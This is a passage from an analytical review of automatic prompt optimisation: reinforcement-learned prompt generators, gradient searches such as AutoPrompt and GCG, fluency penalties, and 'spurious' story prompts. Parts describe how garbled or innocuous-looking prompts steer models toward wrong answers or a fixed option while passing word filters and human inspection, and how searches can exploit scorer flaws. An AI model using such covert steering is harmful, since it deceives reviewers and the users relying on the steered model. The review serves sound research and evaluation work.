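| RLPrompt, 2 tokens | 74.4 | 66.8 |
| RLPrompt, 5 tokens | 75.8 | 68.0 |

On the main datasets, two tokens were enough to beat the hand-written prompts by almost six points, and the mixture of discrete and soft prompts by only about one. Fine-tuning did much better on the further datasets, where those with more classes also had more training examples. The dataset with 14 classes had 224, compared with 32 for film reviews.

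AutoPrompt had reached 91.4% accuracy on film reviews with the full training set, but with only 32 reviews it averaged 75.0%. Its accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, compared with 0.8 for five-token RLPrompt. Deng and colleagues attribute the poor result to AutoPrompt's reliance on the gradient, which only approximates the effect of swapping a token. With plenty of data, each step computes this estimate from new reviews, so the peculiarities of any one batch tend to cancel out over many steps. With 32 reviews, the same peculiarities recur, both when AutoPrompt shortlists candidates and when it tests them.

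RLPrompt had the same 32 reviews, so a lack of data cannot be the whole explanation. RLPrompt runs every complete prompt on all the training reviews instead of estimating the effect of a swap. Its generator also accumulates what it learns over thousands of steps, while AutoPrompt commits to one token at a time. The comparison was also less favourable to AutoPrompt than the original one, because Deng and colleagues fixed the prompt length at five tokens instead of tuning it.

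### Rewriting reviews

Classification rewards need labelled examples, but the reward for rewriting reviews from Yelp, a website for rating businesses, did not need any pairs of original and rewritten sentences. Deng and colleagues used the sum of two automatic marks, for preserved content and target sentiment:

$$R(x, y, s) = \mathrm{Content}(x, y) + \mathrm{Style}(y, s).$$

Here $x$ is the original sentence, $y$ the rewritten one and $s$ the target sentiment. For the final comparison they also scored the output's fluency, multiplied the three scores for each sentence and averaged the products. With GPT-2-xl as the frozen model, RLPrompt's prompts averaged 61.4, eight points more than the hand-written ones. Prompts of five random tokens scored 34.7, barely more than no prompt, so garbling alone does not produce a gain of this size.

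| | Content | Style | Output fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 39.6 | 93.8 | 97.8 | 34.7 |
| Hand-written, average of three | 64.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 53.4 |
| RLPrompt, average of three | 72.1 | 94.2 | 89.5 | 61.4 |

The trained prompts scored higher than the hand-written ones on the two qualities in the reward, but lower on fluency, which the reward left out. The drop in fluency may be partly due to preserving more content, since the best hand-written prompt preserved just as much and had a fluency of 91.6. That prompt also nearly matched the best trained one on the joint score. The clearest advantage of training was therefore reliability, since the three trained sets of prompts all had joint scores between 58.9 and 62.8, while the hand-written ones ranged from 47.4 to 62.3.

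The final comparison scored content with the same measure as the reward, which favours the trained prompts. Human judges also rated 100 outputs per method on a five-point scale, and their ratings gave the same order but a smaller difference. RLPrompt got a combined score of 4.63, the hand-written prompts got 4.49, and a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task got 4.72.

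Deng and colleagues describe no penalty for drifting away from distilGPT-2's normal predictions. Restricting the generator to tokens with high probability under GPT-2 produced prompts that were readable but performed worse on the task.

### Generators that start from a chat model

Since 2025, several groups have trained much larger generators, starting from models that could already follow instructions. *PRL* (Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda, 2025) trained one to improve a short task description by reasoning about it and then rewriting it. The generator in *Prompt-R1* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) converses with a larger frozen model about each question and then gives the final answer itself. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained "advisors" that add advice to each request. The generator in *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) reads ten of the frozen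 model's attempts at a task, marked right or wrong, and writes one prompt for all later questions.

All four use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead of soft Q-learning. GRPO samples a group of outputs, standardises their rewards by the group's mean and standard deviation, and makes the above-average outputs more probable. The standardising step is essentially the z-score that RLPrompt used. GRPO can also include a penalty for drift,

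$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the generator, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The penalty grows as the generator comes to favour tokens that the original model found unlikely.

| Work | Starting model | Reward | Drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | distilGPT-2 with a new layer | Label gap, or content plus style | None described |
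| Batorski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correct format plus task score | $\beta = 0.04$ |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Correct format, then overlap with the true answer | KL term in the objective |
| Asawa and colleagues | Qwen models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Task score | None listed among the changed settings |
| Singhal and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy, or −0.1 for a malformed output | $\beta = 0$ |

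The format rewards measure whether the output has the required layout, for example whether the prompt is between the required markers, but not whether the prompt is good English. Liu and colleagues give credit for the answer only when the layout is complete. If the full format mark is 1, an output with a complete layout and an answer that overlaps 80% with the true one receives 0.8. An output with a format mark of only 0.6 receives −0.4, even if its answer is right.

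Training improves these generators by large margins. Singhal and colleagues report that on Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, their trained generator's prompts raised the accuracy of the frozen gpt-oss-20b by 16.8 points, while the untrained generator's prompts raised it by 5.5. The frozen model reached 51.6% with the trained generator's prompts and 44.8% with prompts by the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol. But on PlanBench, a test of planning with stacked blocks, Claude Opus 5 wrote better prompts than the trained generator (58.1% against 46.6%).

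Batorski and colleagues also tried RLPrompt's published strings on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The five-token strings averaged 63.9% over seven datasets, compared with 80.4% for the prompts Batorski and colleagues produced. Since they did not retrain RLPrompt for Qwen, this comparison mainly tests how well old strings work on a new model.

### Their text stayed readable

Batorski and colleagues' prompts for classifying film reviews changed during training but did not become garbled. After 100 training iterations, the best prompt was a plain instruction to classify the sentence and return only the label. After 1,200, the generator had added a request to consider context and two invented examples, one of them "The acting was superb, and the plot was engaging." The reward did not require examples, but deleting them from a prompt for another task, classifying sentences as subjective or objective, reduced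 accuracy from about 78% to 67%.

Asawa and colleagues print advice from before and after training. In one of their tasks, the frozen model writes reviews for named users, each with a preferred length that only the reward reveals:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{|\text{length} - \text{preferred length}|}{\text{preferred length}}}.$$

One user, Matei, wanted a ten-word review. Before training, the advisor claimed without basis that Matei liked detailed analysis and recommended 500 to 600 words. A 550-word review would have scored about 0.02. After training, the advisor recommended eight to ten words and gave a sample sentence. A nine-word review scores 0.91. For a programming task, the advisor gave a general list of debugging steps before training. After training, it instead gave a single search command to run first.

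The prompt that Singhal and colleagues print for difficult reasoning problems is also fluent. It addresses the frozen model as an "Advanced Reasoning Engine", forbids words such as "probably" and "maybe", and instructs it to assume that every problem has a solution. These are selected examples, not perplexity measurements, but none resembles "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

### What could explain the difference

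The drift penalty isn't necessary to keep prompts readable. Singhal and colleagues set it to zero and still got readable text, at least over 50 training steps. A rough calculation suggests that the penalty of Batorski and colleagues was also too weak to rule out garbled prompts by itself. Suppose the starting model gives "Clone" a probability of 0.0001 at some position and training raises it to 0.9. The divergence at that position is about 8, so a weight of 0.04 gives a penalty of 0.32. GRPO averages this penalty over the tokens, and its standardised rewards are typically around 1 in size. For a prompt made entirely of such tokens, the reward could therefore still outweigh the penalty if the prompt scored one standard deviation above the rest of its group.

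The starting model seems more important. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the generator writes. An instruction-tuned model begins by writing sensible instructions, so training at first selects among those. If each token of a particular five-token garbled string had a probability of one in 10,000, the string would appear on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts, and the generator of Singhal and colleagues made 12,800. RLPrompt's generator lacked this starting point because a new, untrained layer stood between distilGPT-2's knowledge of English and the output. For classification, the generator also received no information about the task except the word "classification", while the later generators received a task description, a request or a set of marked attempts.

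The frozen models also changed. RoBERTa and GPT-2 only continue or complete text, whereas the later models follow instructions, so a clear instruction is more likely to earn a high reward with them. However, the evil twins show that garbled prompts can also steer a chat model such as Vicuna.

Prompt length and the amount of training may also matter. Two or five tokens leave little room for an instruction. The later generators write sentences or whole paragraphs, where one odd token probably changes the reward very little. RLPrompt's five-token runs also tried up to 192,000 prompts, 15 times as many as Singhal and colleagues did. Text that stays readable for 50 training steps could still deteriorate over 12,000.

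The published comparisons don't separate these explanations. Batorski and colleagues tried a smaller generator, one from the Llama family and one that skipped the reasoning step, but both replacement models were already instruction-tuned, and the drift penalty stayed the same. Asawa and colleagues gave their advisor a vaguer starting instruction. It learned more slowly but reached the same reward, so a detailed instruction isn't essential to succeed at the task. They also did not vary the penalty or start from a model without instruction tuning. In their main experiments, Singhal and colleagues compare the generator with its untrained version and with other prompt writers, always without a penalty. The most direct test of whether the starting model keeps the prompts readable would be to change only that model and keep the same target, reward, prompt length and number of steps.

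## What happens when the prompt must be readable

The prompt generators built on chat models wrote readable text without being required to. The older searches did not, so several groups added a reward for fluency or a ban on unlikely tokens. These constraints often made the prompts perform worse. Ungrammatical text may have a real advantage, or good readable prompts may exist but be harder to find.

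Let $M$ be the best score that any string can reach and $M_F$ the best score that any readable string can reach. Let $s$ and $s_F$ be the amounts by which the unrestricted and the restricted search fall short of these. The loss that an experimenter measures is then

$$\text{loss} = (M - M_F) + (s_F - s).$$

The first bracket is the true loss in score from requiring a readable prompt. It cannot be negative, because the unrestricted search could also have chosen any readable string. The second bracket depends only on how well the two searches work, and it can be positive or negative. An experiment measures the sum of the two brackets, but any readable prompt with a known score, even one written by a person, sets a minimum for $M_F$ and so helps to separate them.

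### Only the twenty likeliest tokens

Deng and colleagues trained RLPrompt's generator again to write prompts that make GPT-2-xl rewrite Yelp reviews. This time, the generator could choose each token only from the 20 most probable under GPT-2, given the prompt so far. The rest of the training stayed the same. The average perplexity of the prompts fell from about 254,000 to 82, and one of the new prompts for making a review positive was "I love my life (". The score for preserved content fell from 72.1 to 52.4, and the joint score for content, sentiment and fluency also dropped sharply.

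A content score of 52.4 is closer to the score for random tokens (39.6) than to the unrestricted result. But the three hand-written prompts averaged 64.2, and the best of them preserved as much content as the garbled ones. Readable prompts far better than "I love my life (" therefore existed, so the readability requirement does not explain most of the 20-point loss.

The filter is probably part of the problem. Choosing each of five tokens from the 20 most likely allows at most 3.2 million strings, compared with about $3 \times 10^{23}$ when any token in GPT-2's vocabulary is allowed. Many ordinary sentences contain at least one word outside the top 20 for its position. An instruction that starts with "Rewrite" would probably fail at the first word, since few texts begin that way. "I love my life" passes because each word is a common continuation of the ones before it. The filter therefore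 selects for commonplace text, a much narrower category than readable text. People who write prompts by hand also aren't limited to five tokens.

The same paper gives mixed evidence for classification. Deng and colleagues also gave RoBERTa-large written instructions that described the task and defined the labels. These reached 89.0% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 92.5% for RLPrompt's five-token strings, but only 54.8% on news topics, compared with 80.2%. No one had optimised the instructions, so the gap on news topics is an upper limit on how much accuracy that model would lose if its prompt had to be readable, assuming that the five-token strings were close to the best possible.

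### Evil twins with a penalty for garbling

The evil-twins experiment allows a cleaner test, because each search has a readable solution with a known score. Melamed and colleagues repeated their warm-started GCG searches, which begin from GPT-4's guess at the prompt, with a term for the probability of the prompt itself. The search then minimises

$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid p) \;-\; \gamma \log P(p),$$

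where $d_i$ are the sampled responses and a larger $\gamma$ favours more natural text. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\gamma$, which would reward improbable prompts. The prompts did become more fluent, so this is presumably a misprint.)

In a separate variant, they left fluency out of the score and limited the vocabulary instead. They used the model's tokenizer to split a collection of English texts into tokens, then barred every token that never appeared, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000. The table gives the share of 100 prompts on which each search came closer to the original prompt's behaviour, with ties counting half.

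| Warm-started search | Against GPT-4's guess | Against the plain search |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92% | – |
| With fluency penalty | 81% | 30% |
| With restricted vocabulary | 94% | 56% |

The restricted vocabulary made no statistically significant difference. The Cyrillic fragments and special characters in the original twins are therefore unnecessary, at least when the search can replace them with English tokens. The restriction did not make the prompts grammatical, because English words and word pieces can still appear in any order.

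Plain search won 70% of its comparisons with the search that used a fluency penalty. Requiring readability doesn't lower the best achievable score here ($M_F = M$), because the best possible string, the original prompt, is readable. The loss must come from the search itself or from the penalty, which can favour a more probable sentence over a more accurate one. The penalised search was the only one that didn't lose to the original prompt every time. Its 1% share means either one win or two ties, and ties would suggest that it found the original wording.

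The difficulty probably arises because GCG changes one token at a time. To turn "How can I aerate soil" into "Name two ways to aerate soil", it has to pass through strings such as "Name can I aerate soil", which may be closer to the target in effect but is less grammatical than the original. Plain GCG accepts the swap if it raises the score. With a strong enough penalty on disfluent text, the loss of fluency outweighs the gain and the search stays where it is. Penalising disfluency at every step can therefore prevent the search from reaching the best readable prompts.

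### Fluent prompts about horror films and mascara

Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, had more success with a similar penalty and a different kind of search. Their method, FluentPrompt, places five or ten tokens in front of the text to be classified and adjusts the tokens' vectors in small steps. After each step, it replaces every vector with that of the nearest real token. If $e$ stands for the prompt's vectors, one step is

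$$e_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{Proj}\big[\, e - \eta \nabla \mathcal{E}(e) + \sqrt{2\eta\beta}\;\epsilon \,\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\epsilon$ is random noise and Proj is the replacement by the nearest token. The noise level $\beta$ starts at 1 and shrinks almost to zero, so the search wanders widely at first and settles down later. Physicists use this scheme, called Langevin dynamics, to describe particles that random collisions push about. The noise also produces a more varied collection of prompts. The quantity to minimise combines the two aims:

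$$\mathcal{E} = -\lambda_{\text{task}} \log P(\text{correct label}) - \lambda_{\text{fluency}} \log P(\text{prompt}), \qquad \lambda_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{fluency}} = 1.$$

Shi and colleagues ran the search on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, for film reviews, Amazon product reviews and news topics. For comparison, they also ran it without noise or a fluency term, a version that closely resembles AutoPrompt. The table shows some of the five-token prompts from their paper, with line breaks removed.

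| Task | Prompt | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | (none) | 66.5% | – |
| | garbled string with "disgusting" and "Rated" | 87.6% | over 1,000,000 |
| | Kubrick, "The Shining | 87.5% | 13.1 |
| | disappointing." | 84.4% | 4.1 |
| Amazon reviews | (none) | 75.8% | – |
| | Reviewed experien audition lashesrible | 82.2% | over 1,000,000 |
| | scathing." | 83.1% | 5.1 |
| | mascara | 82.2% | 47.1 |
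| News topics | (none) | 49.7% | – |
| | EStreamFramenetflixnetflixobookgenre | 69.3% | over 100,000 |
| | netflix/genre/netflix | 71.1% | 281 |
| | Synopsis The story is | 69.2% | 9.6 |
| | pmwiki.php/main/Superhero | 65.0% | 2.4 |

On all three tasks, a prompt with far lower perplexity came within about a point of the garbled prompt's accuracy. The researchers picked out these individual prompts, and FluentPrompt had five fluency weights to try, but the results show that a prompt doesn't need to be garbled to reach this accuracy on GPT-2-large.

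The table also shows a weakness of perplexity as a measure of readability. The prompt with the lowest value, 2.4, looks like a piece of a web address. GPT-2 predicts it easily, presumably because the same characters occur together on many web pages, but it isn't a sentence. The ordinary English word "mascara" has a perplexity almost 20 times as high.

Shi and colleagues also compared averages for ten-token prompts with and without the fluency term. The table shows perplexity, converted from the logarithms they report.

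| Task | Accuracy without term | Accuracy with term | Perplexity without term | Perplexity with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87.6% | 88.9% | about 940,000 | about 19,000 |
| Amazon reviews | 75.3% | 86.4% | about 1,700,000 | about 34,000 |
| News topics | 74.6% | 76.4% | about 3,400,000 | about 25,000 |

The fluency term raised accuracy on every task. An extra requirement cannot improve a perfect search's score on the quantity it optimises, so the search without the term must have missed better prompts or overfitted its training examples. The Amazon result suggests that it missed better prompts, because without the fluency term ten tokens averaged slightly less than no prompt (75.8%), although a five-token string had reached 82.2%.

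But the prompts in the right-hand column are not readable either. Their perplexity averages 19,000 to 34,000, while uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary would give about 50,000. Shi and colleagues produced them with a fluency weight of 0.003, the smallest of the five they tried and the one with the best results. A little pressure towards fluency thus helped the search, but this does not show that the typical readable prompt performs as well as the typical garbled one.

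Some of the fluent prompts seem to work by correcting a bias. Language models tend to prefer label words that were common in their training text. If GPT-2 is too ready to answer "positive", then a word like "disappointing" before the review may restore the balance. To test this, Shi and colleagues gave the model a neutral input, "This is a movie review", and measured the entropy of its answer,

$$H = -\sum_{y} P(y) \log P(y).$$

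Effective prompts tended to produce higher entropy, meaning a more even split between the labels, than an empty prompt or less accurate hand-written ones. With two labels, an even split gives an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.33. The researchers then searched for prompts without any labelled examples, rewarding only balance and relevance to the subject. On average, these prompts scored seven points higher than a strong method that also used no labels. Balance and relevance are therefore likely to be causes of the accuracy.

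### Sampling questions instead of optimising them

Nando Tezoh and colleagues also included the prompt's probability in the score, but adding this term to GCG did not make its prompts fluent when the search started from random tokens. Their method, BayesPrompt, keeps the combined score but changes the search. Given an answer $a$, it looks for a question $q$ as follows.

1. A reverse model writes a first question. This is a Llama 3.2 model that the researchers tuned on questions and answers in reverse order, so that it reads an answer backwards and continues with the question from its last word to its first.
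2. The program proposes a small edit $q'$. It replaces one or two tokens with a probability of 60%, inserts one with 20% or deletes one with 20%. New tokens come from a language model's predictions for that position, so they usually fit the text on at least one side.
3. It accepts the edit with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{P(a, q')\, Q(q \mid q')}{P(a, q)\, Q(q' \mid q)}\right).$$

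4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and keeps the final question.

$P(a, q)$ is the probability of the question multiplied by the probability of the answer given the question. $Q(q' \mid q)$ is the chance of proposing the edit from $q$ to $q'$, and the two $Q$ terms correct for edits that are easier to propose in one direction than in the other. If the $Q$ terms cancel and $P(a, q)$ is half as large for the new question as for the old one, the program accepts the edit half the time. It can therefore pass through a worse sentence, such as "Name can I aerate soil" in the earlier example, on the way to a better one. Unlike GCG, it can also change the length of the question.

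On the test questions, this method produced the most fluent prompts of the methods compared, and their fluency was closest to that of the real questions. The model was slightly less confident of the right answer with these prompts than with the real questions.

Plain GCG had made the model more confident in the answer than real questions did. But a readable sentence containing the answer might raise that confidence more than a real question does, so the experiment doesn't show how well the best readable prompt would work. The comparison also favoured BayesPrompt, which started from a fluent question while the other methods started from ten random tokens. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report that the other methods also improve greatly when they start from the reverse model's question, so part of BayesPrompt's advantage comes from its starting point rather than its sampling.

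None of these experiments rules out a small performance loss from requiring prompts to be readable, especially for short prompts on older models. The large losses come from particular searches and filters, and in two cases a much better readable prompt was already known.

### Readable prompts about lighthouses and burnt scrolls

All of the searches so far start from token vectors or a list of tokens and have to be pushed towards English. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) instead started with fluent English and pushed it away from the task. They use "spurious prompt" to mean a readable instruction whose wording has nothing to do with the questions the model will receive.

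The language model Qwen3.5-27B wrote the candidate prompts. For school mathematics problems, its instructions prohibited words about numbers or calculation and words that encourage good performance, such as "correct", "precise" and "verify". They encouraged a mysterious tone, with rituals, sealed rooms and secret files. A filter then rejected any candidate that contained a term from the task's list of banned terms.

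The search began with 24 candidate prompts. Batorski and colleagues ran the frozen model with each one on part of the training questions, kept the five with the highest accuracy and had the generator write 24 variations on them. They did this for three rounds, each time with new questions and some old ones, and then chose the final prompt using separate validation questions. The search scored about 96 prompts in total, compared with up to 192,000 for RLPrompt, and needed no gradients or probabilities from the frozen model.

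The winning prompt for Qwen3.5-27B on the mathematics problems describes an archivist who burns each inquiry until "only one symbol survives the flames". It also includes instructions to use few words and to start the last line with "Final answer:". The frozen model solved 92.0% of the problems with prompts of this kind, compared with 83.1% with the best of seven general-purpose prompts.

The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of questions on mathematics, medicine, science, general knowledge and murder mysteries. The step-by-step prompt asks the model to reason in steps. PromptWizard is a program that tailors a prompt to each set of questions. Its prompts can describe the task, unlike those from the spurious search.

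| Frozen model | Step-by-step prompt | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Spurious prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.9% | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.8% | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

On the two small models, spurious prompts were about as good as the best general prompt. On the two larger models they were clearly better, and on the largest they also beat PromptWizard by five points. The comparison with PromptWizard is fairer, because the spurious prompts were chosen from many candidates for their performance on labelled examples, while the general prompts were not tuned for these questions.

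### How unrelated the prompts are

To check that their prompts were unrelated to the tasks, Batorski and colleagues averaged a model's internal vectors for each prompt and for a description of the task, then measured how closely the two averages pointed in the same direction. The spurious prompts were about as far from the task descriptions as deliberately irrelevant texts, such as one about restoring a lighthouse lens.

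This test mainly detects shared subject matter, and many of the prompts describe the required action through a metaphor. One prompt for multiple-choice science questions describes four tiles, only one of which fits an empty slot. Another, for general knowledge questions, offers several beams for a bridge and asks for the one that holds the load. A reader who knows that a list of options will follow can recognise an instruction to pick the one that works.

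The generator's instructions encouraged this. They called for prompts that would "subtly induce a disciplined response style" and listed useful devices, including a single final statement and no discussion of alternatives. Accuracy also depended on the generator's skill. When the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B wrote the prompts, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on the school mathematics problems fell from 92.0% to 79.3%.

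The metaphors are more obvious in the prompts for other goals. One prompt, meant to make a model choose wrong answers, describes a weaver and calls for "the option that feels like a mistake in the weave". Another, meant to make a model answer with prime numbers, requires a result that cannot be "arranged in rows or split into smaller pieces", which is close to a definition of a prime number. Both passed the word filter because they contain none of the listed terms.

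Success on these other goals was uneven. The clearest result was in getting the model to choose option A. On a set of elementary science questions, Llama-3.2-1B chose A 35% of the time when told to always pick the first answer, but 82% of the time with spurious prompts. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate rose from 90% to almost 100%.

When the goal was wrong answers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, spurious prompts led to error rates between 72% and 81%. Random guessing would give 75%, so those prompts may have stopped the models from using their knowledge without making them avoid the right answer. The elementary questions give better evidence of steering, because Qwen3.5-27B normally answers about 95% of them correctly but chose wrong answers 81% of the time under spurious prompts. When asked directly for the most incorrect answer, it chose wrong answers 92% of the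 time.

The claim about prime numbers is weakly supported. Under spurious prompts, the four models gave a prime number in 14% to 15% of cases, regardless of size. We would expect this if the models were mostly answering the questions normally, and the paper doesn't report how often they produce primes without steering. A direct command raised the share to 66% for Qwen3.5-27B.

### Replacing the story with nonsense

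If the story does not matter, nonsense should work as well. Batorski and colleagues had their generator write prompts in which at least 65% of the tokens were invented strings of letters, digits and punctuation, then searched as before. The table shows the results on GPQA, compared with the best of the seven general prompts for accuracy and with the direct command for option A.

| Frozen model | Goal | General prompt or command | Spurious | Nonsense |
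|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Accuracy | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% |
| | Option A | 51.1% | 68.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Accuracy | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% |
| | Option A | 63.3% | 63.9% | 38.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Accuracy | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| | Option A | 71.1% | 69.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Accuracy | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |
| | Option A | 92.2% | 99.7% | 56.7% |

(The paper's own version of this comparison gives only 28.9% and 25.6% as the best general results for Llama and OLMo. Those are the scores of one particular prompt, and its main results contain higher ones.)

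Nonsense prompts did as well as the stories on accuracy with Qwen3.5-27B. The 0.8-point difference is less than one question, since the gaps between possible scores imply a test of about 90 questions. With so few questions, even a difference of several points could be chance. On the three smaller models, neither kind of prompt clearly improved on the best general prompt.

However, the nonsense prompts keep some English. The generator's instructions allowed about 20 ordinary words plus a rule for the final line. The printed example for accuracy includes "Pick the mark", "No extra text", "One char" and "Do not write more", and it ends with a request for the option letter only. Without the invented strings, it is still a clear instruction to choose one option and write nothing else. The stories contain much the same instruction. The experiment therefore shows that the story is unnecessary for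 accuracy, but not that the nonsense contributes anything. Testing that would require removing the nonsense and keeping the English.

To make the model choose A, a prompt must convey that the first item is special, which the leftover English doesn't do. The stories can, for example by describing a cave in which only the first breath is visible. That would explain why nonsense did so much worse on this goal. Batorski and colleagues go too far in concluding that such specific steering strictly requires a coherent story, because their generator tried only a limited number of nonsense strings and had no gradients to guide it. Wallace and colleagues had already pushed a classifier strongly towards one answer with triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes".

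### A limit of 256 tokens

The short final answer may explain much of the gain in accuracy. According to the paper's appendix, the frozen models could write at most 256 tokens per question, or somewhat under 200 English words. A step-by-step solution to a competition problem often needs more. If the output breaks off before the answer, the model presumably gets no credit, even if its reasoning was correct. A prompt that keeps the output to a few words prevents this cutoff.

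The results for Qwen3.5-27B fit this explanation well.

| Questions | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.1% | 83.1% | 92.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 34.0% | 33.3% | 46.0% |
| Mixed subjects, difficult (MMLU-Pro) | 48.8% | 60.2% | 67.1% |
| Science, difficult (GPQA) | 41.1% | 49.6% | 54.4% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 82.9% | 82.3% | 88.1% |
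| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 70.0% | 71.3% | 69.3% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 95.8% | 96.1% | 95.7% |

The spurious prompts improved results most on questions that tend to require long working, and not at all on elementary ones. Some of the baselines are also suspiciously low. With a general prompt to step back and consider the underlying principle first, Qwen3.5-27B solved 54.1% of the school mathematics problems, while OLMo-3-7B, about a quarter of its size, solved 65.7%. The larger model is unlikely to lack the ability, but it would run into the length limit more often if it writes longer explanations.

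The strongest evidence comes from a search for one prompt that would work on all seven sets. The best prompt for Qwen3.5-27B was an "Output Filter Directive" instructing the model to remove introductions, explanations and justifications and give only the result. It contains no story. It averaged 73.3%, as good as the separate prompts for each set, and did better than them on competition mathematics, with 50.7%. A plain instruction about format was therefore enough to produce the whole average gain on this model.

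Some results don't fit this pattern. The prompt that Batorski and colleagues print for competition mathematics on Qwen3.5-27B includes an instruction to describe a candlelit room and the scratch of a quill, which should make the output longer. They also rebuilt a murder-mystery prompt for Qwen3.5-0.8B piece by piece. With only the rule about the final line, accuracy was close to chance, and adding the duty, the tone of voice and the role raised it considerably. But the test probably had only about 50 questions, and two of the added pieces lowered the score, so it is hard to say which pieces mattered.

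The researchers do not describe how they extracted answers from the output, and they did not repeat the comparison with a higher token limit. In their steering tests, they required the direct commands to use the same "Final Answer:" line so that differences in answer extraction would not distort the results. It is unclear whether the general prompts in the main comparison also had this line. Batorski and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues, who argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that rigid answer matching can exaggerate how sensitive models are to their prompts. Repeating the comparison with a limit of several thousand tokens and the same final line for every prompt would show how much of the 13-point gain over general prompts remains.

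### Reading a prompt and predicting its effect

Researchers want readable prompts partly so that a person could check them before use. Checking only helps if the person can tell from the text what the prompt will do, and the examples above show that people can't always tell, even when the prompt is readable.

The prompt 'Kubrick, "The Shining' is easy to read, but few people would guess that it raises GPT-2-large's accuracy on film reviews by 21 points. On Amazon reviews, "mascara" and "scathing" work about equally well, although only "scathing" is obviously connected with judging a product. Balancing the label words could explain why "scathing" works, but finding that explanation required measuring the model's bias, which the prompt alone doesn't reveal.

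A reader can also understand a prompt's purpose and still be wrong about its effect. The demand for a result that cannot be split into smaller pieces clearly hints at prime numbers, but there is no good evidence that the models followed it. The nonsense prompts are mostly unreadable, yet a reader can predict fairly safely from their few English words that the model will reply with a single letter.

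Neither perplexity nor a list of forbidden words can measure this kind of understanding. The weaver's instruction to pick the mistake in the weave would pass both checks, although a person reading it alongside a multiple-choice test would probably be suspicious. Researchers could measure understanding directly by showing people pairs of prompts, asking which will score higher or what each will make the model do, and comparing their guesses with the model's behaviour.

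## Control experiments on what the search exploits

A searched prompt can raise a model's score in several ways. It may draw out a skill that other wordings leave unused. It may only change which answers the model tends to give regardless of the question. It may lead the model to answer in the form the scorer accepts, such as "Norway" where another prompt produces "Norwegian". Or it may exploit a flaw in the scorer, such as a rule that accepts only one of two correct words. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers need a separate control for each.

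### A prompt that only moves the default answer

In this invented example, a model classifies film reviews with two different prompts. When there is no review to read, it gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 under the old prompt and 0.5 under the new one. The model takes the same evidence $e(x)$ from review $x$ in both cases and adds it to a default $b_z$ that depends on the prompt $z$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{positive} \mid z, x)}{P(\text{negative} \mid z, x)} = b_z + e(x).$$

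On this scale, the old default is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85, and the new one is 0. The last two columns show the probability of "positive".

| Review | Evidence $e(x)$ | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Positive | −0.2 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Negative | −0.4 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Negative | −0.6 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Negative | −2.0 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
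| Blank | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The model answers "positive" if the probability is above 0.5. It classifies four of the six reviews correctly with the old prompt and five with the new one. The new prompt corrects two negative reviews, but the model now misclassifies a positive one that it had got right only because the old prompt favoured "positive". It still ranks all six reviews in the same order, so it is no better at telling positive reviews from negative ones.

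An experimenter can measure each prompt's default by giving the model a blank input, then subtract that default from every answer. In the example, the two prompts then give identical results, so the whole gain came from the default. A prompt that improved how the model processes the input would keep some of its gain after the subtraction. With real models, the default may depend on the kind of blank (an empty string, "N/A" or a masked word), so it is safer to try several.

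### AutoPrompt's result on factual recall

The main case is LAMA, a test of factual knowledge that *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced. It turns facts into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". Prompt researchers use a part of it that covers 41 relations, such as place of birth or employer, with up to 1,000 facts each. The model gets credit if its most probable token is the correct answer.

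Shin and colleagues ran AutoPrompt separately for each relation, using up to 1,000 other facts of the same kind for the search. With BERT, the resulting prompts reached 43.3%, compared with 31.1% for hand-written prompts. The best earlier set with one prompt per relation, which other researchers had mined from text and paraphrased, reached 34.1%. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT "contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated". For birthplaces, for example, the same prompt is used for every person in the test, so it can't contain anyone's birthplace. If the model names the right place, that information seems to have been in the model already.

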